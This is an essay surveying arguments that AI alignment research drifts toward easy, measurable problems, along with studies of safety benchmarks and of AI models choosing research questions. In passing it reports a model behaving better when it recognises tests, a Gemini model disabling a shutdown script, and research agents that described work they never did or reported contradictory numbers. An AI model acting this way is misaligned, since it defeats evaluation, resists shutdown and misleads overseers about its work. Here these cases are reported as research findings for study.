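According to the argument for drift, funders can easily see whether research has produced anything, but it is very hard to measure how much it improves humanity's chances of survival. Researchers with something to show therefore keep their funding. They also feel that they are making progress, so they carry on.

Easy problems produce visible results sooner. Wentworth imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of the diamond in the vault. She learns why it is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to AI governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue with each other so that a person can judge who is right. He gets small but tangible results, and stays. Both decisions are reasonable, but alignment research has lost the person who understood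 the harder problem.

Wentworth also thinks that people turn away from hard problems before they have seriously tried them. His third newcomer, Carol, realises that a system could make its failures undetectable by tampering with its sensors. She wonders whether anyone could solve ELK without relying on the sensors at all, but she can't see how to start, and within seconds she is thinking about something easier. Afterwards she justifies the switch, perhaps by saying that the easier version is still useful, or that future AI systems will solve the hard part.

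Something similar may happen inside companies. Wentworth describes the head of an AI company who consults two safety thinkers, one who believes alignment is incompatible with racing to build powerful AI and one whose views leave some room for racing. The company adopts a version of the second thinker's views and keeps racing.

Wentworth says that the essay assumes the drift rather than trying to prove it. He links to earlier essays for the case against particular lines of research, and apologises to researchers for speculating about their thinking. He also grants that easy problems would be selected even if they were the right ones to work on. The essay therefore explains how a drift could happen, but is not evidence that one has happened.

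The story about Carol is the weakest part. Wentworth believes that someone who flinches from a hard problem will always find another excuse if you refute the first. But a researcher with good reasons for choosing an easier problem would also have an answer ready, so having one doesn't show whether someone is flinching. Some of Carol's excuses are also ordinary methods. Mathematicians often add an assumption to make a problem manageable, then try to remove it.

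### Plans that miss the hard part

In an earlier essay, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made a similar complaint with one problem in mind, which he calls the "sharp left turn". He expects that AI systems will at some point quite suddenly become capable in a wide range of new situations, but that their good behaviour won't carry over in the same way. He compares this to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants, yet humans became clever enough to invent birth control.

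Soares asked whether each of more than a dozen plans would deal with this problem. One was to train AI systems to be truthful, then ask them whether they are plotting anything. He replied that nobody knows how to keep a highly capable system pursuing any chosen goal, even a simple one such as making as much diamond as possible, and that truth is much harder to specify than diamond. The plan therefore assumes that someone has already solved the hard part. Another plan was to divide the work among many narrow AI services. Soares thought this was an attempt to avoid the problem, and that somebody else would build a dangerous general system before the services could prevent it.

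He was more positive about interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, but thought its researchers were aiming too low. He summed up his forecast for the field as "death by problem not assailed".

The essay isn't a reliable survey, because most of it consists of conversations that Soares invented, and he did not check most of them with the people concerned. He was slightly surprised by how many plans had some bearing on the hard problem, and part of his complaint was that few people worked on those plans. But his test is useful even to someone who doubts that there will be a sharp left turn. The test is whether the research would solve the problem you are worried about if it fully succeeded.

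### Selection in numbers

Some invented numbers show how strong the selection could be. Suppose 50 researchers work on hard problems and 50 on easy ones. In a given year, each person on a hard problem has a 5% chance of producing something visible, and each person on an easy problem has a 60% chance. If only those with visible output stay, an average of 2.5 people remain on hard problems and 30 on easy ones:

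2.5 / (2.5 + 30) ≈ 8%

The share working on hard problems falls from 50% to about 8% in one year. The calculation does not include the value of the work, so the result is the same however valuable the hard problems are.

The share of researchers working on hard problems then depends on the newcomers who fill the empty places. If half of them choose hard problems, the share recovers to 36% and eventually settles at about 30%. If they copy the people who stayed, it remains at 8% and falls below 1% after the next round of selection. Carol's flinch and the advice of mentors may therefore matter more than who loses funding.

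We can use the same numbers to compare remedies. Wentworth wants to recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physics PhD, because he thinks they can see ways to start on the hard problems, and to have them form a community mostly separate from the current field. Funders could instead be more patient, or give credit for a clear explanation of why an approach fails, like the one Alice had after her months on ELK.

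| Change | Share on hard problems after selection |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| Funders wait three years for visible output | 13% |
| Skilled recruits have a 20% yearly chance on hard problems | 25% |
| Funders also count a well-explained failure, which 40% of people on hard problems produce each year | 42% |

The ranking depends on the invented figures, but patience helps less than one might expect, because after three years nearly everyone working on an easy problem has something to show. Giving credit for failures is also risky, because a funder has to tell a useful explanation from an excuse. ARC's prizes for ELK proposals were a step toward giving such credit.

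### The case for looking where the light is

Researchers may be able to reach the hard problem only by working on easier ones first. ChatGPT grew out of GPT-3, which was largely a bigger version of GPT-2. Many people who studied language thought such systems were only learning surface patterns, so work on them could easily have looked like a distraction from the real problem of intelligence. Most machine learning papers from those years contributed little to what followed, but the field still moved very fast. So alignment could be making progress even if most of its research is unimportant.

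That history is only partly encouraging, because the developers of language models could test whether each version was better and had no deadline. Solving an easier version of an alignment problem helps if the lessons still hold without the simplification, but researchers may not find out whether they do until a dangerous system exists.

Another reply is that nobody knows which problems matter. Wentworth treats ELK as a hard problem that too few people keep working on, while Soares lists it among the plans that assume the hard part away. Großmann (2026) doubts the goal itself in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, arguing that human intentions and values don't define a single stable target and that even well-aligned systems could do harm through their effects on society. If people who worry about streetlighting can't agree on which problems are important, a researcher who ignores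 easy problems may spend ten years on a hard one that turns out not to matter. I think this is the best reply to Wentworth, but it is also a reason to be less confident in the popular topics.

*Look Under the Light Post* changes one detail of the joke. When the policeman asks whether the man dropped his keys under the light, the man says he doesn't know. It then makes sense to search where he can see, especially if other people are searching under other lights and will call out if they find something. The essay recommends that people work on problems that suit their skills, as long as they believe those problems are relevant, and especially if others are neglecting them.

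Suppose each of 20 places has an independent 3% chance of containing a solution. If 20 people search one place each, the chance that somebody finds a solution is:

1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46%

If they all search the same place, the chance of success is 3%. The division of labour therefore works only if different researchers find different places easy to search, and those who read the same papers and use the same tools may not. It also fails if none of the easy places has any chance of success, which is roughly what Wentworth believes.

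Work on present systems also provides feedback. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay from late 2025, argues that long-term progress usually breaks down into shorter steps, and that research with feedback moves faster for the same effort. It applies this argument even to people who expect very powerful AI to be 20 years away. In the comments, the researcher Richard Ngo objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for, and that much of the field no longer aims at a solution. Rohin Shah replied that nearly all progress comes from small improvements, and that these could greatly reduce the risk from AI without "solving" alignment.

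Shah's reply is persuasive if the danger comes from faults that researchers can already observe. Soares expects little further warning from current systems, so a long run of good results on them would not reassure him much. The amount of research the field publishes cannot settle this disagreement.

### What researchers publish

The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* sorted a year of papers and posts, up to November 2025, into research agendas. These are some of its counts:

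| Research agenda | Listed outputs |
|---|---|
| Attacking current models to see what they do | 57 |
| Sparse coding (splitting a model's internal activity into simpler parts) | 44 |
| Tests of what models can do | 34 |
| Control (getting safe work from models that may be hostile) | 22 |
| Agent foundations (the mathematics of goals and decisions) | 10 |
| Extracting latent knowledge | 9 |
| Debate | 6 |
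| Proofs that a safety method works given enough resources | 4 |

Adding up whole sections gives 183 outputs for evaluations and 65 for theory. This is the pattern Wentworth would predict, since it is much easier to test an existing model than to prove something about a future one. But the topic is a poor guide to difficulty or importance. A test for deliberate deception may address the hardest problem directly, and a theorem may address nothing. Extracting latent knowledge, Alice's problem, even has more outputs than debate, Bob's. (Some of that work probably studies easier versions of the problem.)

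Counting papers also misses a lot of work. The reviewers estimate that more than 500 people, in some sense, work on adjusting models' behaviour during training, mostly at AI companies, but they list only 18 outputs for the two agendas under that heading. They admit that they "mostly capture legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that people can already write papers about. Their count therefore favours visible output, as Wentworth says funders do. They spent only about two hours on each entry, and one commenter found that three titles in one section did not exist.

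The *Shallow Review* also counts how many agendas could address each of several problems that one school of thought considers central. It lists 24 for the difficulty of specifying human values and only six for the tendency of a goal-directed system to resist correction. These counts can't show a drift without the number of people behind each agenda, or similar counts from earlier years.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found different gaps in papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Safety and reliability made up 20% of the papers from companies (255 of 1,272) and 14% of those from universities (438 of 3,140). The companies' safety work focused on alignment and testing, with little on risks that appear after release and almost nothing on AI agents. Someone worried about those risks would agree with Wentworth that the field neglects what matters, but would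 have researchers study products in use rather than theory.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

Some safety work may be easy in a different sense, because the problem it measures shrinks when developers build a more capable model for reasons other than safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked how often this happens. It combined 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, using the weighted mixture on which the models differed most. For the 26 chat models, this score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test results. The study then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability score.

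| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.29 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful choices in text adventures | −0.50 |
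| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

The ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so the first four safety benchmarks are hard to distinguish from them. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the study, says that around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capabilities. A company could raise its score on such a benchmark by training a bigger model, then advertise the result as safety research. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing".

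The choice of measure can matter more than the topic. Ren and colleagues studied calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Language models' scores on one common measure, the Brier score, had a 0.96 correlation with their accuracy. Their scores on another measure, which isolates the gap between confidence and accuracy, had a 0.20 correlation. Ren and colleagues concluded that the correlation is hard to guess, so researchers should calculate it for each benchmark.

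A high correlation doesn't show that research on a problem is useless, because it is measured across different models, whereas a safety researcher usually wants to know how a new method changes the same model. This objection is especially strong for QuALITY. Researchers can use its questions to test whether a weak supervisor gets correct answers from a stronger model, which is different from measuring the stronger model's raw score. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good either, since random scores would also produce one. The sycophancy result contradicts the idea that popular, testable problems go away as models become more capable, because the more capable models in the study did worse.

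Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested whether safety benchmarks for AI agents track general capability. They ran four benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of these, R-Judge, models classify records of an agent's behaviour as safe or unsafe, and the link to capability depended on the scoring method. Average accuracy across safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with scores on a general knowledge test, while accuracy on the safe records alone correlated at 0.16.

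The standard R-Judge score has a worse fault. It gives 0.69 to a program that always answers "unsafe", and five of the 21 models scored lower than that, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree. AgentHarm, another of the benchmarks, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails counts as safe. Of the 18 models that completed the three main benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score and the worst score for recognising safe records.

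Wang and colleagues also nearly drew a false conclusion. With seven models, R-Judge and AgentHarm seemed to be negatively correlated (−0.64), but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and also found serious shortcomings in how they measure risk. These studies show that a researcher can easily raise a safety score without making anything safer, but they don't show how many researchers have spent their time doing so.

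### An interpretability team changes direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, has given the clearest account of drift from inside a project. The team used to aim to reverse-engineer neural networks, ideally to the point of understanding nearly everything that happens inside them. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which express a model's internal activity as a combination of a few parts from a large collection. The team hoped each part would correspond to something a person could understand, such as a particular city or a tone of voice.

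The team measured progress mainly by how accurately the tool could reconstruct the original activity with a given number of parts. Accuracy improved, but nobody knew how low the error had to be, or what a slightly lower error would let anyone do. Looking back, the team members thought they had learned little in the first six months about whether the tool could do what they wanted.

Tests of practical uses were more informative. The team had predicted that a classifier built on the tool's parts would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The tool also did poorly at removing knowledge from a model. It was good at finding things nobody was looking for, such as signs inside a model of whether it recognises a person's name. The team decided that this was useful but did not justify so much of the field's effort, and cut back its own work on it. The 44 papers and posts on sparse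 coding in 2025 suggest that not all other researchers did the same.

In late 2025 the team announced a wider change, which *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes as a move towards research that people can check on today's models. Each project now needs a "North Star", meaning a goal that would clearly help prepare for very powerful AI, and a proxy task that measures progress towards it. Success on a good proxy task would convince you that you were closer to the North Star.

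The team's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. Its rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, largely because it had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. The North Star is to stop future models from acting differently when tested, and the proxy task is to stop a current model from doing so. Anthropic researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity that correlated with being in a test, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

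The example shows that a simple method can expose a misleading test result. The true rate may not be 8%, though, because subtracting the pattern could have changed the model's behaviour in other ways. The team calls this a core difficulty of the task.

The new approach could correct streetlighting or be another case of it. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the old goal, arguing that understanding the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on, and that researchers are finding simpler and more faithful descriptions of parts of networks. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that once interpretability has to beat methods that take less effort on a measurable task, the work that survives will be whatever beats them, even if it explains nothing. This applies Wentworth's selection argument to interpretability, with the proxy task as the streetlight.

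DeepMind's account of the sparse autoencoder work is a good argument against the idea that aiming at deep understanding protects a team from drift, because that ambitious project also had a measurable proxy, and a worse one. But *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a mostly favourable review, points out that the team never explains how a researcher using the new approach would notice that a proxy has stopped tracking its goal. The team does warn of the danger. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", would do very well on a test made of such admissions but miss a careful liar. The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways the proxy and the goal could diverge, and to change the proxy when they do.

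### Signs of drift in a project

Suppose a researcher sets out in January to detect when a model is deceiving its developers. By April the project is about telling true statements from false ones, because there is a good collection of labelled statements. By September the aim is to raise accuracy on that collection from 91% to 93%. Each change made the work easier, and the researcher may never have decided to stop studying deception. Comparing the first written description of the project with the latest draft takes a few minutes and will often reveal that the goal has changed, which is harder to notice if nobody wrote down the original goal.

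Changing goals can be reasonable, since a researcher may have learned that the first goal was impossible or ill-posed. When DeepMind's team changed its goal, it announced the change, gave reasons and said what it was giving less attention to. It is more worrying when a paper's introduction is still about deception but every experiment is about labelled statements, or when researchers change their justification each time someone challenges it but keep doing the same daily work.

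Another warning sign is that nobody can say what score would be good enough, as happened with the sparse autoencoders. Researchers can ask themselves what they would do differently if the score were 93% rather than 91%. If they can't name anything, raising the score has probably become the goal.

Two simple comparisons can show whether a new method's gain is meaningful. The first is to run the same test on a more capable model without the method. If that model improves just as much, the project may be solving a problem that would have gone away by itself. The second is to try the crudest possible solution, such as always answering "unsafe" or simply asking the model. When DeepMind's team investigated why a Gemini model sometimes disabled a shutdown script, they started by reading its written reasoning. The model seemed confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. After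 they rewrote the instructions to say that shutdown came first, the model complied every time, so they did not need a more complicated method.

Researchers who make a simplifying assumption, such as that the sensors are reliable or that the model isn't trying to hide anything, should decide in advance when to test their method without it. If they keep postponing the test, the easier problem has replaced the original one. DeepMind's team uses a similar rule for open-ended exploration. They aim to find out within about two weeks whether a direction is working, and advise extending a fixed period of exploration no more than once if it hasn't led to a proxy task.

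Someone working on a hard problem can drift too, by pursuing the same ambitious goal for years without learning anything new about it. They may not have a score that could mislead them, so they can check for drift by trying to name an approach they believed in a year ago and have since ruled out. Alice could have named one after a few months.

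## Can AI models choose good research questions?

By late 2026, AI models had proved several famous conjectures that mathematicians had worked on for decades. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), its newest models also solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, and took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. These results are strong evidence that models can solve hard problems, but little evidence that they can choose good ones, because people had already posed these problems (Fermat wrote down his theorem in about 1637) and decided that they mattered.

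People still decide what most AI research agents work on. For instance, when Anthropic set agents to work on alignment, it gave them the problem. In a May 2026 assessment, the evaluation group METR found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas (cited in *rTaste*, Kanke 2026).

Choosing a research question has no established right answer that a model's choice can be checked against, unlike a proof, which a computer can check. Researchers who test a model's taste therefore have to decide what to treat as right. They have used other scientists' choices, citation counts and the results of experiments, but a good choice can score badly on any of them.

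### Do models choose what researchers choose?

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) judged AI agents' research proposals against the papers that researchers published between January and August 2026. The agents searched a collection of literature from four areas of computer science, up to the end of 2025, and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. They ran on Llama 4 Scout, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and K2 Horizon, so the study did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

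One comparison measured the overlap between the papers each document cited. If a proposal cites 20 papers, a 2026 paper cites 30, and 5 appear in both lists, the overlap is 5 out of 45 distinct papers, or about 11%. In the other, a language model judged whether two ideas shared a problem, motivation, approach or research plan, and rarer kinds of agreement counted for more. On average, the agents reached about 26% of the human level on citation overlap and 18% on similarity of ideas.

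The human level is the score that the 2026 papers get when compared with one another. It is far below 100%, and for ideas in machine learning systems it was only 13.6%. Researchers mostly have different ideas, so a proposal that resembles no 2026 paper isn't necessarily a bad one. The human authors also knew things that the agents didn't, since someone writing in August can respond to a paper from March.

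Zhong and colleagues conclude that the agents are much better at finding the directions a community works on than at turning them into concrete approaches. They published the detailed figures for two of the models. Averaged over the four areas and four ways of instructing the agents, the shares of 2026 papers that found a match were:

| Part of the idea | Matched by other 2026 papers | Matched by Llama 4 Scout | Matched by DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
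|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 24.3% | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| Motivation | 35.9% | 12.1% | 2.7% |
| Approach | 5.0% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Research plan | 5.0% | 1.1% | 0.04% |

Both models matched people's problems far more often than people's approaches, but so did other people, because an approach is more specific. As a share of the rate in the human column, Llama 4 Scout did slightly better on approaches (31%) than on problems (26%). DeepSeek-V4-Flash did worse on approaches (5%) than on problems (8%), but 8% is already very low. For these two models, choosing the problem seems to be a large part of the difficulty.

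The better evidence for Zhong and colleagues' conclusion comes from broad labels for tasks and methods. In automated research, DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents that could read one another's proposals covered nearly all of the tasks that the community worked on and most of its methods, but only about half of the combinations of task and method that people had used. The agents had just searched the field's literature, so knowing its broad topics is a modest achievement.

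Matching human ideas doesn't guarantee good proposals either. Of the six models, Llama 4 Scout's proposals matched the most human ideas but got the lowest ratings from expert reviewers, perhaps because a vague proposal is easier to match. Eleven reviewers assessed 96 proposals and 96 papers from 2026 without being told which were which. On a scale of 0 to 100, the proposals scored 4 points lower than the papers for presentation and 20 points lower for expected success.

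The reviewers saw few overlooked good ideas among the proposals that resembled no human paper. They rated these proposals 26 points below comparable papers on expected success, while proposals that did match a paper were 15 points below. However, the reviewers correctly identified 86% of the proposals as coming from an AI, which could have lowered their ratings. The papers also had an advantage because they came from projects that had worked well enough to write up. Even so, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals scored higher than the papers on soundness and contribution.

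*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) tested a smaller decision. Eight models were given the goal and results of a recent machine learning paper and two possible next steps to choose between. One was the paper's own recommendation, and the other came from a similar paper. In one example, a team had trained an AI system to answer scientific questions by searching biomedical papers. The team wanted to give it tools for following citations and judging how reliable a source is. The alternative was to let human experts approve or redirect its decisions, which also seems reasonable.

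The models saw each of the 80 pairs in both orders. A model agreed with the authors only if it picked their option both times, which random guessing would do 25% of the time. Agreement ranged from 45.0% to 67.5% across the eight models, which included Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro. On 24 of the pairs, at least four models preferred the other option in both orders, so the models often disagreed with the authors on the same pairs.

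Ten people also tried 23 of the pairs, making 95 choices in total, and picked the authors' option 61% of the time. Each person saw only one order, so guessing would have given them 50%, and their score can't be compared directly with the models' scores. Their result does suggest that the authors' preference is a weak standard. A crude rule that picks whichever option has wording more similar to the rest of the paper would agree with the authors on 80% of the pairs, more often than people or models did, without assessing which option is better.

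Even a model that agreed perfectly with researchers would choose research questions only as well as they do. It would share their tendency to crowd onto familiar problems, and the field may not need such a model when thousands of people already choose this way.

### Judging alignment proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, the researchers were confident, and the two proposals' overall scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale.

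Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher agrees with the preferences in the test 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. The test has so few pairs that the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to 50%, though they were among the best models at other kinds of work.

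Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. This implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models comparing pairs like these pay too much attention to how well each proposal answers the question. Eighteen pairs are too few to be sure, but researchers often face this kind of choice, for instance between two ways of studying deception.

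The researchers themselves often disagreed. Their estimated agreement before discussion was 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance. It rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only confident judgements made after discussion, and to 77% when they also excluded close calls. Some disagreements had mundane causes, such as one person misreading a proposal. Others were about whether a technique would work, which discussion can't always settle. So for many pairs of alignment proposals, there may be no expert consensus for a model to match.

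Models may also be too generous as reviewers. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu et al., 2026) tests them on 1,099 machine learning proposals, reconstructed from conference submissions and labelled with the conference reviewers' soundness scores. Kanke describes the result as a strong bias toward approval. Many models are similarly willing to answer faulty questions, but the bias matters more here because a reviewer who approves nearly everything doesn't help researchers choose between proposals.

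### Learning taste from citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, didn't need to ask experts, because they used citations as the standard. They define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with high potential impact, and a paper's impact as the total number of citations it can be expected to receive:

impact = expected citations in year 1 + expected citations in year 2 + …

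Researchers trained models on about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period. Each model read the titles and abstracts and was rewarded for picking the paper with more citations. Qwen3-30B, an open model, improved from 69.7% to 82.7% on the main test. On papers from 2025, published after the training data ended, it improved from 71.7% to 83.1%. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the main test without this training, so strong general models may already have most of the ability.

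Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, had the largest gain, from 5.3% to 61.9%, but this probably wasn't a gain in taste. An answer counted only if the model picked the right paper in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%. A model that scores 5.3% must be failing in some simpler way, such as always picking whichever paper comes first, and training would have fixed that too.

Tong and colleagues then used the trained judge to teach another model to propose ideas. The second model reads a paper and suggests several follow-ups. The judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins, so an idea that wins four out of five gets 0.8. In later comparisons, the trained model's ideas looked more promising than those it had produced before training. These results were predictions, because the ideas had not been turned into papers whose citations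 could be counted.

There is good reason to doubt that this is research taste, because citations depend on much besides quality. Trehan and Chopra point to earlier research suggesting that citations reflect the visibility of the author and laboratory, the prestige of the journal or conference, and network effects more than the quality of the research. The number of people already working on a topic also matters, as it does in research on human genes. A judge trained on citations would probably learn to prefer popular topics, and a model trained to score well with that judge would propose more of them.

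The other reason is that an abstract usually reports the results, so the judge often knows that a method worked, which a researcher choosing a project does not yet know. The judge's score mostly measures how well it recognises finished work that other people will cite. That ability could help someone decide what to read, but it is much less useful for choosing a project.

### Running every proposal

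The computer scientist Chenglei Si and colleagues found in blind comparisons that experts rated research ideas from language models as more novel than ideas from human researchers. Kanke recounts that when researchers later carried out ideas of both kinds, the models' advantage disappeared. People did the work in both cases, so poor engineering by AI agents can't explain the change. The result shows that the models' ideas had looked better on paper than they turned out to be, but not that they were worse than the human ones. The original comparison dates from 2024, so newer models might do better.

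Kanke's own study tested six models from autumn 2026. Each model read seven papers on language processing that had appeared in August and September, and proposed five small experiments for each paper, once as a single agent and once as a team of copies with different roles. Before any experiment ran, the model stated what result would count as a success, estimated its probability, and ranked the five experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol then tried to run every experiment, including those ranked last. This gave Kanke a record of rejected ideas, which studies of human scientists lack.

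The models proposed 415 experiments. AI judges rated 194 of them (47%) as sound, valuable and new. Of those, 73 (about 18% of all proposals) also went beyond the original paper in a way that few researchers would have thought of. About 66% of the completed experiments built on the paper, 24% checked one of its claims, and only 5% opened a new direction. For one paper, about a faster way to generate text, all eight attempts by the four larger models began with the same check of an argument in the appendix.

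| Model | Sound, valuable and new, out of five (alone / team) | Non-obvious and beyond the paper, in total |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.57 / 3.29 | 42 of 70 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.00 / 3.71 | 42 of 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.33 / 3.14 | 10 of 65 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.43 / 2.86 | 7 of 70 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.71 / 2.00 | 13 of 70 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 0.14 / 1.00 | 12 of 70 |

The four larger models produced worthwhile experiments at similar rates. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol were far more likely to suggest something surprising, but the AI reviewers more often recommended a larger follow-up study for the experiments of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, so an obvious experiment can still be worth doing. Teams did somewhat better than single agents on average, but the difference could be due to chance.

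The models were much worse at choosing among their own proposals. A model's first choice was also the auditors' favourite in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. This is weak evidence of taste, because the model's choice did only 3 percentage points better than simply taking the experiment it wrote down first (95% confidence interval −8 to 15). The two were the same experiment in 47% of cases. First choices were also no more likely than random picks to be sound, valuable and new.

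The experiments that a model wrote first tended to be less original than those it wrote later. Kanke had the models separately list obvious follow-ups to each paper, and these lists included 61% of the experiments that a model wrote first, compared with 35% of those it wrote fifth. The models also tended to rank experiments higher when they were likely to succeed. Their first choices met the criteria for success that they had specified in advance 47% of the time, compared with 29% for their last choices.

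Kanke scored the forecasts with the Brier score, for which lower is better:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the result occurred and 0 if it didn't, so a forecast of 70% gets a penalty of 0.09 if the result occurs and 0.49 if it doesn't. The models averaged 0.192, better than the 0.240 they would have scored by always giving the average success rate from the other papers. But a fresh copy of the same model, which was given only the paper and the descriptions of the experiments, did about as well. The original model had also been able to read the code and search the literature, but this didn't measurably improve its forecasts.

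Bad engineering explains little of this, since 412 of the 415 experiments produced a result. GPT-6 Luna has a different weakness. Its experiments were sound as often as those of GPT-6.1 Sol, but only 38% gave informative evidence about the hypothesis, compared with 74% of Sol's. The uninformative experiments ran as planned, so the fault was in how the model formulated them.

The study has no human baseline, and AI models did all the judging. The auditors saw the results before judging, so they may have favoured experiments that had worked. The models also had the information that every experiment would run, so a careless ranking had no consequences. Kanke suggests giving models and human researchers the same limited budget for their own experiments. Until somebody does this, we won't know whether scientists, unlike the models, would choose an idea that beats the first one they listed.

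### Poor choices or poor work?

When an AI agent runs a whole project and writes a bad paper, it may have chosen a bad question or done the work badly. One way to distinguish these causes is to have people choose the question.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked ten scientists, most of them connected with US national laboratories, to suggest unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and list the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nine AI agents each attempted all 15 resulting projects. None of the 135 submissions met every condition, and 114 failed an honesty check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

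Experts had picked these directions, so a poor choice of problem can't be the reason. But the projects tested more than execution, because about half of them left the agent to work out which experiment would answer the question. The standard was also strict, since a submission had to pass every item. Honesty varied widely among the agents: GPT-6 Astra passed the honesty check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six, Claude Opus 5.5 on four, and the other six agents on none. GPT-6 Astra also graded the papers, including its own.

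Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test with the same ambiguity in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Agents had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, even though the agents spent thousands of dollars on computing for their experiments. It isn't clear from that score alone whether the agents had poor ideas or tested good ones poorly.

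The records of a long project can help separate the two. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agent's papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

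The agents completed all the engineering without help, and the directions they first proposed closely resembled the authors' own. Their later decisions were worse. They tested their ideas on small datasets they had picked by hand or made up, found no effect, and reported this as a real finding. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction again. AI reviewers criticised the drafts over dozens of rounds and never recommended acceptance, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both stopped with hours left and more than half of the money for the model unspent.

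These are failures of research taste in the broad sense, but they are weak evidence of how well the agents would choose a question, because they couldn't choose theirs. Ethan Perez's habit of comparing a slow project with the best alternative might have helped, since the agents had enough time and money left to try something else.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the results, and they may have preferred their own approach. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they found nearly all the same failures, so the software probably did not cause them. Both models are older than those in Kanke's study.

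### Leaving the question to the model

Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, went further and let an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol choose what to study. Its instructions were to look for societal problems it could investigate with open data, starting from technologies that had become possible since about 2024. In each of five runs, the agent wrote 15 to 17 candidate questions, checked and scored them, picked one, and carried out the study on a laptop. No human gave it research advice, but GPT-6 Astra criticised the leading candidates. This criticism changed how the agent compared or measured things in every run, but never changed which question it chose.

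The agents could not see one another's work, yet four of the five chose studies that used the same new kind of data. This data summarises a year of satellite images of each place as a list of numbers. The last two studies also used the same inventory of American wetlands. One was about finding small wetlands on a map, and the other was about matching wetlands that have similar water levels through the year.

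The instructions asked for open data, so this isn't evidence that models naturally prefer it. The agent also had to find a recent technology with public outputs and public answers to check them against, and few technologies have both. An important problem without a public dataset therefore had little chance of being chosen.

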